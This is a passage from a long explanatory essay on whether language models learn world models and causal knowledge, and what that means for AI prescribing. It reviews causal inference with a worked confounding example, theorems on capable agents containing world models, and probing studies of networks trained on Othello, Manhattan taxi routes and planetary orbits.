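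LeCun's better point is that text leaves out what everybody already knows, because people don't write it down. Fridman objected that text still conveys common knowledge indirectly, since a joke about someone knocking over a cup implies that cups fall and break, and there are many such jokes. LeCun answered that most of what babies learn about the physical world is not present in text in any form. Neither offered a way to measure how much text leaves out. LeCun's examples of what AI still cannot do, such as learning to drive in about 20 hours or clearing a dinner table, are all physical skills.

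### Which medical knowledge is missing

This argument applies to prescribing only if safe prescribing depends on knowledge that text does not contain. Some of medicine clearly does depend on such knowledge, and a surgeon who had only read about surgery would be dangerous. Written descriptions can't fully convey how a rigid abdomen feels, how much force a suture will bear, or how a child who is about to deteriorate looks.

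Choosing a drug, by contrast, requires knowledge that nobody picks up in childhood by looking around, such as the fact that one medicine slows the breakdown of another in the liver. Doctors learn this, like most of the general knowledge behind a prescription, from textbooks, guidelines and trial reports. The researchers who discovered it relied on measurements, which they then published. The written record has gaps, such as unpublished trials and unrecorded local habits, but watching the physical world for four years would not fill them.

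A more serious gap is that text can leave out facts about the individual patient. Two people may both have "chest pain, comfortable at rest" in their notes, even though one is grey and sweating. Alaswad and colleagues describe text as a lossy projection of the underlying state, meaning that many states can produce the same words. They point out that more training data may not resolve the ambiguity, and in this example it won't, because nothing in the notes distinguishes the two patients.

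But that is a limit of the input. Any system given the same note would fail, including one with a perfect world model of cardiology, and so would a doctor on the telephone. Solving the problem requires more information about the patient, from an examination or an electrocardiogram, and a reliable system would have to detect that it needs this information and request it.

### When the text holds everything needed

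Marcus argues that language models lack a stable record of the current situation that they update as things change, even when the text contains all the information they need. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), he gave GPT-2, an early language model, the start of a story in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 continued the story with seventeen frogs on the log. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025), he observed that much later models could recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves, even though they also had access to the earlier moves.

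Current models handle the frog example correctly, and newer models tend to overcome examples of this type within a generation or two. The underlying worry is that developers fix the failures people have noticed and leave the others in place. LeCun similarly argues in *Learning Abstractions* that developers can train a model on the common questions, but there is always a long tail of rarer ones, and a system that seemed very clever may fail on a basic point because the question takes an unfamiliar form. This argument is more relevant to medicine than the comparison with a child's eyesight, since patients with rare combinations of conditions are in the long tail by definition.

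Alaswad and colleagues tried to test this with FLUX, a new game whose rules they wrote entirely in ordinary language. They turned the rules into an explicit simulator and trained game-playing agents inside it. These agents won about 79 per cent of their games overall, while language models that worked from the text won about 11 per cent. The language models' mistakes included making illegal moves and losing track of the state of play.

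The gap is large, but the agents had both an explicit record of the state and practice at the game, whereas the language models had only read the rules. A person who had only read the rules might also lose to an experienced player. A fairer test would let the language model consult the simulator, or give both sides the same practice. The experiment also counts against the claim that text carries too little information, because the text of the rules was enough to build the simulator. It suggests that a language model may do better with a separate model of the situation, at least over many moves.

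### Seeing and doing

The remaining argument is that a system that only observes cannot learn what would happen if someone intervened, for example by choosing a treatment. Language models learn from existing text, without acting on anything.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a ladder of three levels of causal question: association, intervention and counterfactuals. *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models* (Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with exercise. An association is that people who exercise more tend to have more muscle, which leaves open whether exercise builds muscle or muscular people like exercise. An intervention is assigning people to a training programme and seeing what happens to their muscles. A counterfactual question is whether someone who followed the programme and gained little would have gained more on a different diet.

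Data from one level are generally not enough to answer questions at the next. For example, doctors treating 200 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill, might give a drug to most of the severely ill patients and few of the mildly ill ones.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 severe patients | 40 of 80 recover (50%) | 8 of 20 recover (40%) |
| 100 mild patients | 18 of 20 recover (90%) | 64 of 80 recover (80%) |
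| All 200 patients | 58 of 100 recover (58%) | 72 of 100 recover (72%) |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by ten points in both groups. Yet treated patients recover less often overall, because most of them were severely ill to begin with. Severity here is a confounder, something that influences both who receives the treatment and how they fare. To find the effect of giving everyone the drug, we have to weight each group by its share of all patients, and not by its share of the treated:

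P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

Without the drug, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60. Treating everyone would therefore raise recovery from 60 to 70 per cent, although the observed recovery rates, 58 per cent with the drug and 72 per cent without it, make the drug look harmful.

Suppose now that no one recorded severity. The data would contain only the bottom row, which would look exactly the same if treatment were random and the drug really was harmful. A learner that sees only these figures must give the same advice in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them, however large the network or the number of patients.

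Recording severity isn't enough either. If doctors had assigned the drug at random and someone had assessed severity a day later, the table could have the same numbers. But they would then mean that the drug had raised the number of severely ill patients from 20 in 100 to 80 in 100, and the bottom row would be the correct comparison. To choose between the two readings, we have to know whether severity was assessed before or after treatment, which the numbers don't show.

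This part of the argument is mathematical and applies to every kind of learner. A separate world model trained on hospital records faces the same difficulty as a language model. Alaswad and colleagues, who favour world models, accept that one trained only on passive observations may learn spurious correlations.

Counterfactual questions are harder still, and even a perfect experiment may not answer them. If 50 per cent of severe patients recover with the drug and 40 per cent without it, the drug may rescue 10 per cent and harm no one. It may instead rescue 50 per cent and harm another 40 per cent, who would have recovered without it. A trial would give the same two percentages in both cases. But a doctor deciding what to give the next severe patient usually needs to know only the average effect in such patients, which is a question about intervention.

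### Text that reports experiments

The premise that a language model only observes is weak. The model learns passively, but its training text includes the results of other people's interventions. A trial report gives recovery rates for patients whom researchers randomly assigned to treatment, and textbooks explain why a comparison like 58 with 72 can mislead. A model trained on such text has more to learn from than the bottom row of the table. The sentence "severity was assessed at admission" also supplies the fact missing from the numbers.

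Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a system can learn from passive data how to find out about causes. They trained agents only to imitate recorded examples of an expert who first experimented to find out which variables affected which, then used the result to reach a goal. The agents could afterwards discover and use causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Language models trained on next-word prediction could also apply such a strategy to new problems when prompted with a few worked examples and explanations.

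An important requirement is that the system can intervene while it is in use. A software agent can change a line of code and rerun the program, but a system that advises on prescriptions cannot try both drugs on a patient to see which one works, unless the condition is mild and stable and a doctor can safely switch between them.

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept that text contains causal facts, but conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly when correlations between words happen to reflect those facts. If many documents state that altitude affects temperature, a model can repeat this without being able to work out a causal relation from data. In their view, the model is reciting causal knowledge without having any of its own, and their tests suggested that the models of the time did not even recite it very reliably.

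Accurate recitation would be good enough for much of medicine. Few doctors have derived the effect of a blood-pressure drug from data, and a doctor who correctly remembers a good trial gives good advice. The objection becomes serious when there is nothing to recite, for instance when a patient takes drugs that nobody has tested together or differs from everyone in the relevant trial. Reliability then depends on whether the model can combine known mechanisms to reach a new conclusion.

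### Tests of causal reasoning

Two studies from 2023 show how much language models' causal reasoning depends on familiar facts. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues asked models which of two named quantities influences the other. Their best method, based on then-current OpenAI models, was right 97 per cent of the time, 13 points better than earlier algorithms that worked from numerical data. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues removed the familiar names and wrote more than 200,000 questions that describe which variables are correlated and ask whether a causal claim follows. The seventeen models they tested scored close to chance. Further training on such questions helped, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables.

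That is roughly what the causal parrots view predicts. But all of these models are more than three years old and lack the training on reasoning traces that later models received, so the results are weak evidence about what current systems can do.

The May 2026 study by Prosperi and colleagues applies Pearl's levels to HIV treatment. Patients with HIV often take other medicines, some of which interact with their antiretroviral drugs. The researchers had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each write 30 short cases with yes-or-no questions, ten at each level. A question about association might be whether taking two drugs together is associated with a complication. A question about intervention concerns whether a patient on one drug would face a higher risk after starting another. A counterfactual question concerns whether a patient who took both drugs and suffered the complication would have avoided it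 without one of them.

Seven model versions then answered all 60 questions five times each. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Each large model was fairly consistent across its own repeated answers, with scores from 0.62 to 0.96. Different models agreed with each other much less. The highest score for a pair from different families was 0.52, between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

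Agreement with the answers that accompanied the original cases was even lower, averaging between 0.15 and 0.41. Compared with each model's overall figure, agreement was about 0.12 higher on questions about association and about 0.12 lower on counterfactual questions. When the original answer to a counterfactual question was "no", GPT-4o answered "yes" 44 per cent of the time, so its errors overstated how often avoiding the drug would have spared the patient.

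These scores do not measure accuracy, because the original answers used as the answer key also came from language models. Six specialists in pharmacy, medicine and HIV rated the cases, answers and explanations at only 3.42 out of 5 on average. They also agreed with each other less on the counterfactual cases than on the others.

The most useful result is that a model can give consistent answers that rarely match the original ones. One version of Llama 3.3 70B had the highest agreement with itself, 0.96, and the lowest agreement with the original answers, 0.15, even though the same model had written half of them. A hospital that tested this system by asking each question several times would have found it very consistent. When the researchers gave the two large models a relevant document, such as a treatment guideline, along with each question, agreement between repeated answers fell from 0.77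 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and from 0.96 to 0.78 for Llama, and agreement with the original answers did not improve.

This study also tested models that newer ones have since far surpassed, as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both date from 2024. The yes-or-no format is also a problem at the counterfactual level. When asked whether a patient would have escaped liver damage without the antibiotic rifampin, one model replied that it was impossible to say definitively, because liver damage has many causes and the outcome might depend on the patient's underlying liver function and other medicines. The answer key gave "yes" for a similar case. The trial with 50 and 40 per cent recovery shows why declining to choose may have been the better answer.

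## The theorem that capable agents contain a world model

LeCun and Marcus start from how language models learn and infer that something is missing. Other researchers start from performance. If a system acts well enough in its surroundings, it may be possible to prove that it contains a model of them, however its developers built or trained it. The best-known result of this kind is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions.

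### The good-regulator theorem

The idea goes back to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system to keep the outcome steady. One of their examples is a hunter who adjusts to each pheasant's flight so that the shot hits. They measured steadiness by entropy, which is lowest when the same outcome occurs every time.

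If the regulator gives different responses to the same state, and they lead to different outcomes, then shifting probability towards the response with the more common outcome would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy. So in the best regulators, all responses to a given state lead to the same outcome, and dropping all but one of them doesn't change the outcomes. The regulator then follows a rule that assigns one response to each state, which Conant and Ashby called a model of the system.

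That is a very weak sense of "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof lets the regulator see the state directly, so a device that copies its input would count as a model. Richens and colleagues add that a rule that gives the same response in every state would count too. Conant and Ashby accepted that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered these needlessly complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that researchers have built many artificial systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but the observer attributes these beliefs, and they may be trivial.

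In Wentworth's repair, the regulator receives some information, stores part of it, and only then learns which of many tasks it has to perform. Later proofs rely on this idea. If the tasks are varied enough, and the regulator stores as little as it can while still performing every task optimally, its memory must hold the probability of each possible state of the system, given the information it received. A doctor who takes a history without knowing which decision it will inform has a similar reason to record anything that might matter.

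### Coping with changed conditions

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) varies the conditions instead of the tasks, and proves that an agent that decides well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To judge which patients are most at risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

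The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an option gains 3 units under one shift and loses 1 unit under another. The first shift occurs with probability q, and otherwise the second occurs. A good agent will choose the option only if 3q is greater than 1 − q, so it switches at q = 0.25. An observer who sees the switch learns the ratio of the gain to the loss. With enough different mixtures of shifts, the observer can work out which variables affect which, and how strongly. The recovered model is more accurate the closer the agent's decisions are to optimal.

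Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions under such shifts. They did not prove that a system with such a model will use it.

The necessity result has two limits. It applies only to agents that can cope with shifts in all the relevant variables, which is a lot to require of any doctor. The proof also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as estimating a patient's risk, whereas a prescription is meant to affect the patient. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

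### An agent with many goals

The 2025 theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and its transition model gives the probability P that action a in state s leads to s′. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can see the state, that the probabilities stay constant, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Medicine meets none of these conditions exactly, because doctors cannot observe everything about a patient, bacteria become resistant to drugs, and death is irreversible.

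The simplest goal is to reach some state, either at the next time step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, and a goal can also allow alternatives. For example, a doctor can provide care either by examining, diagnosing and prescribing, or by referring the patient to a specialist. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest alternative.

The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time if the best possible agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time, and about 89.9 per cent if the best would succeed 99.9 per cent. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense and still be much less reliable than prescribing requires.

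### How the agent's choices reveal probabilities

Suppose an observer wants to know how often action a in state s leads to s′. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives, both requiring it to return to s and take action a some fixed number of times. The first alternative succeeds if s′ follows at most r times, and the second if it follows more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one alternative, so the agent is in effect betting on how often s′ will follow.

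If P is 0.3 and there are 10 attempts, the chance that s′ follows at most twice is 38 per cent, and the chance that it follows at most three times is 65 per cent. A perfect agent will therefore bet on "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and on "at most r" when r is 3 or higher. An observer who sees only these bets can infer that s′ follows about 3 times in 10. An agent with δ = 0.1 would have to switch at the same point. The wrong bet at r = 2, for example, would have a 38 per cent chance of success instead of 62, far below the nine-tenths of the best possible chance that δ = 0.1 requires.

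With many more attempts, some of the bets are nearly even, and an imperfect agent can get those wrong. These errors make the switching point less distinct, but each attempt is a smaller fraction of the total, so the estimate still improves. The observer can repeat the procedure for every combination of s, a and s′ to recover the whole transition model without looking inside the agent.

### The error bound and rare events

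Let P̂ be the estimate that the observer gets from the bets. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each attempt takes up two steps of the goal, and the initial commitment takes up one more, so a depth of 101 allows 50 attempts. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the denominator is 100 × 0.9 = 90, which gives these limits:

| True probability P | Largest possible error | Error relative to P |
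|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 148% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 471% |

The guarantee is quite strong for common events. It also holds at a high failure rate if the goals are long enough. The same limits apply to an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) when n is 901.

The guarantee is nearly useless for rare events. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in 1 per cent of patients, estimates of zero and 2.4 per cent are both within the error limit. An event with a probability of 1 per cent has a 60.5 per cent chance of never occurring in 50 attempts, so a perfect agent will bet on "at most r" for every r, including zero, exactly as it would if the event were impossible. Its bets would start to change only if the probability rose above about 1.4 per cent. To guarantee an error of no more than 0.1 percentage points, the agent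 would have to be competent at goals about 22,000 steps long. Fatal reactions also violate the theorem's assumptions, because the patient cannot return to the earlier state for another attempt.

The agent may know more than the bound guarantees. But the theorem gives no assurance about events like System B's two penicillin errors.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the bound does. So the result seems to hold even for agents that fail at some goals, at least in a very small environment.

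### Agents that need to know less

A second theorem in the same paper concerns agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, which must follow directly from the first action. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices do not narrow down the transition probabilities at all. The agent needs to know which action gives the best chance, but not how good that chance is. If drug A is more likely than drug B to lower a patient's blood pressure by tomorrow, the agent should choose A, whether the two chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 9 and 8 per cent. An exam question about the best next drug is close to this case, so the first theorem does not imply that an agent that scores well on such questions has a world model.

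An agent with a single goal also needs little knowledge, even if the goal is distant. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for one goal contains an amount of information about the environment equal to the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, or less than six characters of ordinary text. A full transition model of an environment that size can have 1,900 independent probabilities.

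Richens and colleagues show that an agent can achieve any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables affects the other. Suppose a protein in the blood and inflammation in a joint rise together. An agent can learn how each existing drug changes both without learning whether the protein causes the inflammation. It would need to know that to predict whether a new drug that removes only the protein would reduce the inflammation. Adapting to new conditions, as in the 2024 theorem, therefore requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals under the old ones.

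### Random agents and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and can see the true state. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, and patients' true states are partly hidden. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, but the price is a looser bound. For N attempts it is

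|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L / (3N) + 1 / N, where L = log(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ))

With 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, the error can reach 0.12 when P is 0.5. When P is 0.01, it can reach 0.049, nearly five times P. The proof also requires δ to be less than one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, even though we can't learn anything about P from its choices.

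The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds because Cifuentes still defines goals in terms of the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result can fail. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, a perfect agent needs no knowledge of how they differ. A medical system trained to produce good-looking records rather than good patient outcomes would be closer to the case where goals refer only to observations.

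*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average across the goals. Its choices still reveal roughly what each action would do, but not the answers to counterfactual questions. Nayebi also proves a result about memory that applies directly to System B. Suppose two patients look the same today, but their histories support opposite predictions, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right. An agent whose memory treats the two histories alike must lose, on average, at least 44 per cent of the success it could have had on such pairs. But if such cases make up 2 per cent of the evaluation, the overall loss may be only 0.9 per cent. An agent within 1 per cent of the best possible average could therefore have forgotten every patient's allergies. In Nayebi's words, no such theorem can cover distinctions "that are never tested by the goals".

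The earlier theorems also assume that the agent knows which task or changed conditions it faces. Yamin and colleagues study agents that have to work this out from experience, such as a system moved to a new hospital without a description of its patients. Such an agent's memory must distinguish between environments that call for different actions at the same point. But to recover how those environments work, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory holds enough information to predict how well each action would serve a set of extra test goals.

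### From agents to language models

A language model that receives instructions and acts through software tools is an agent, so the theorems can apply to it. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) make this connection most directly in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They prove that an agent that is good at using a certain set of feasible actions to achieve goals expressed in language must contain a partial world model covering those actions.

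In their experiment, a language model predicted the results of moving blocks on a simulated table, and a simple planner used the predictions. With three blocks, the planner never completed the task within ten steps when it considered every possible action. When it considered only the actions that the language model had first judged feasible, it took five steps on average. The researchers ran each method only four times, and part of the gain came from searching fewer options. The result suggests that a language model can usefully guide some actions while simulating the whole environment poorly, but it does not test the theorem.

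None of this work shows that a particular language model is competent enough for the theorems to apply in medicine. That would require evidence that the model can achieve many different long-term goals for patients at close to the best possible rate. The strongest evidence of long-term competence, from METR, comes mostly from software tasks. At most, it supports inferring a model of how software behaves, not of how patients respond to drugs.

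When the 2025 theorem applies, the agent's choices, taken together, encode the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem does not show how the agent uses this information or whether the agent plans with it. A table of the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, although Li and colleagues would presumably deny that it has a world model, as they did with the tic-tac-toe table. A language model could also encode the probability of a side effect in its pattern of choices and still misstate it when a doctor asks.

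Both sides can therefore use the theorem. Someone who agrees with LeCun can argue that, since broad competence requires a world model, developers should build one deliberately. Richens and colleagues think the result favours such designs. A defender of language models can answer that the theorem doesn't require a separate module, and that training on enough varied tasks would produce the model anyway. Richens and colleagues also suggest that this could explain how unexpected abilities emerge in large models. The two arguments are compatible, because the theorem shows only that a competent agent has a model. The critic still has to show by other means that language models lack an adequate one, and the defender has to show that they are competent in the domain where they would be used.

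## What sequence predictors have been shown to learn

The theorems about capable agents do not show what any particular network has learned. To find out, researchers train small networks on sequences from a world whose rules they know exactly, such as a board game or a street map, and compare what the network has learned with those rules. Experiments on Othello, taxi routes and planetary orbits each led to a dispute about whether the network had a world model, and later work revised the initial conclusion each time.

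### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are occupied at the start. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a person given only the list of moves would have to replay the game to find out which colour is on a square.

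Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move in Othello from the moves so far. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with no rules and no information about which squares are next to each other. They trained one version on most of a set of about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. On new games, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the championship version's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

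Memorising games cannot explain the synthetic version's result. Othello has four possible opening moves. When the researchers removed every game that began with one particular move from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

A network can predict legal moves without representing the board, as the uniform guesser in cumulative Connect-4 showed, so Li and colleagues also trained probes. A nonlinear probe could tell whether a square was black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activity until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the predicted moves with those legal on the altered board. They had to repeat the adjustment at each later layer, because otherwise the next layer tended to restore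 the original colour.

The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both illegal moves the network predicted and legal moves it missed. In a further 1,000 cases, where no legal game can produce the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These results are the strongest part of the evidence, since stored associations between familiar sequences would be of little help with boards that never occur.

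Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white had error rates above 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for ownership was up to 99.6 per cent accurate. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player on an odd-numbered turn or to the opponent on an even-numbered one. No weighted sum of ownership and turn gives the right colour in all four cases, so a linear probe for colour had to fail. Using ownership instead of colour, the researchers could flip a disc by adding a fixed vector at each layer, which left 0.10 errors on average.

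Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal representation of the board does not explain everything it does. In the second half of a game, the network often identified the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it had worked out the full board. Empty squares are more likely to be legal moves late in the game, so cruder rules may be enough by then. But editing the board representation still changed late-game predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network probably uses both the board and cruder rules.

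The championship version is a much weaker case. Vafa and colleagues' compression test checks whether different routes to the same state allow the same continuations. The synthetic version scored 0.98 and the championship version 0.00. They also had the networks play games in which a program sometimes replaced a move with a random legal one. When each move had a 1 per cent chance of replacement, the championship version completed only 66 per cent of games without an illegal move; at 10 per cent, it completed 5 per cent. The synthetic version never fell below 96 per cent, even when the program replaced half the moves. At a 1 per cent chance per move, only about 45 per cent of 60-move games contain any replacement, so a single unexpected move was usually enough to lead the championship version to make an illegal one.

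Its fairly low rate of illegal moves may therefore come more from the predictability of expert play than from any grasp of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) provides some support for this, repeating the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on 20,000 games, the models made illegal moves 5 to 20 per cent of the time on championship games but 24 to 42 per cent of the time on synthetic ones. After training on all 20 million synthetic games, every model had a rate below 0.1 per cent, although this rose to 2.8 to 6.2 per cent when the models had to produce two moves at once. Earlier training on ordinary language did not reliably help.

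The most recent challenge concerns what a network carries over to a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took networks that predicted Othello moves well and trained them further to output the whole board. Even when a network got the board wrong, its version often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks recover only "enough of" the board to work out the next move. But their other results count partly against this. They also trained networks to report which colour had more discs, which the rules for legal moves don't require. A network that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one of the same design that started from scratch. So the first network had learned a good deal about the board that it could reuse.

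### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained three taxi networks, including the one described earlier with a readable location but a compression score of 0.10. They took the start and end points of real rides and built routes on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest route for each trip, another from the routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic, and the third from random walks. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and then a list of directions such as "north" and "east".

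All three networks produced valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new trips, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then tried to reconstruct the map implied by the random-walk network's routes for 6,400 randomly chosen trips, inventing a street only where no real one fitted the directions. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. When the researchers instead used perfect routes with random errors added at the same rate, the map was much closer to the real one, which suggested that the network's errors were not just random.

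Detours also caused failures. A program sometimes replaced the network's turn with the legal turn that the network had ranked lowest. With a 1 per cent chance of replacement at each turn, the shortest-route network's share of valid trips fell from 99 to 66 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance, it fell to zero, while 93 per cent of the random-walk network's trips were still valid. The random-walk network's share fell to 51 per cent with a 75 per cent chance.

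Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the activity of the random-walk network. They computed the average pattern of activity for each intersection, subtracted the overall average, and used the results to identify the taxi's location on new rides. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, this method was right at least 90 per cent of the time.

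To test whether the network used these patterns, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one turn from the destination but required different turns. When the taxi reached the first intersection, they subtracted its pattern from the network's activity and added the pattern for the second. The network's next turn was correct for the second intersection in 93 per cent of 200 trials. This never happened without the edit, and it happened 8 per cent of the time with patterns for random intersections.

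The network also represents the streets, in what amounts to a transition model of the city. When the researchers activated the pattern for an intersection and supplied a direction, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6 per cent of streets. A separate representation indicates the direction of the destination, and the taxi went north when the researchers fixed this representation at north.

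Beckmann and colleagues trace many of the errors that Vafa and colleagues found, which the network makes despite having a good map, to interference. The patterns for 4,516 intersections mostly occupy a space of 244 dimensions, so they overlap, and activating one partly activates others. This is called superposition. The signal for the true location is usually strong enough to dominate. It becomes much weaker when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination, and the network may then produce an illegal turn that would be legal elsewhere. Such positions made up 0.1 per cent of those on ordinary rides but 5.4 per cent in the map-drawing test, where the shortest route was typically 32 moves, compared with 9 in training. The network made an illegal turn on 8.5 per cent of these long trips, and on 25.6 per cent of trips where three in four turns were open to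 replacement.

Many mix-ups do no immediate harm because intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar patterns. Then the network can often recover the right location from its record of recent positions.

To test whether a weak location signal causes the failures, the researchers strengthened it by adding the correct pattern after every move. The share of long trips with an illegal turn fell from 8.5 to 2.7 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The share of detour trips that succeeded rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, so about three-quarters of the detour failures remained. Interference therefore explains most of the illegal turns on long trips but much less of the detour failures, unless a better correction would have prevented more of them.

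The reanalysis also shows that a low compression score can reflect the difficulty of the rest of the trip rather than a failure to identify the current intersection. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same place, 94 of which failed the compression test. In every pair, the network's activity at the end of both routes indicated the correct intersection. The problems arose during the long continuations that followed. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the initial routes the same lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17.

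This defence covers only the network trained on random walks. The other two have poor maps:

| Training routes | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Streets recovered by a probe | Long trips without an illegal turn | Successful detour trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

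The network that almost always found the shortest route on ordinary trips was one of the two with poor maps, and Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion still seems right for it. The random-walk network had more training data than the others, but the simulated-traffic network was the same size as the random-walk network and had about a third as much data, so the type of route probably matters a lot.

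### Having a map, finding one's place and using it

Whether a network "has a world model" combines several questions. A network can have an accurate map but the wrong location on it, or have both right but fail to use them to reach its goal. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the compass from the random-walk network, its turns stayed legal, but it could seldom reach distant destinations. The two networks trained on shortest routes had a working compass but a poor map.

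Navigation also depends on more than the quality of a network's map. Beckmann and colleagues trained a narrower network on random walks and found that its map was about as good as the large network's. But the narrower network confused its location about a third as often and completed 77.5 per cent of detour trips, compared with 63.1 per cent for the large network.

The same distinction applies to prescribing. A system might correctly represent that penicillin is dangerous for people allergic to it, but fail to register that a particular patient is allergic. Or it might register the allergy and still prescribe penicillin, because penicillin usually follows the patient's diagnosis in its training data. An exam question about penicillin tests only the general knowledge, and asking the system to list the patient's allergies tests only whether it has registered them, so testing whether it uses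 both requires checking what it prescribes.

### Planetary orbits

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling objects and much else:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

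They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, using a small number of true values. A planet's mass cannot be inferred from its path around a much heavier star, so they included two true values for each test orbit, which left only the distance to account for. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. On one sample of solar systems, the best formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Each of the other four samples produced a different formula, none close to Newton's. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

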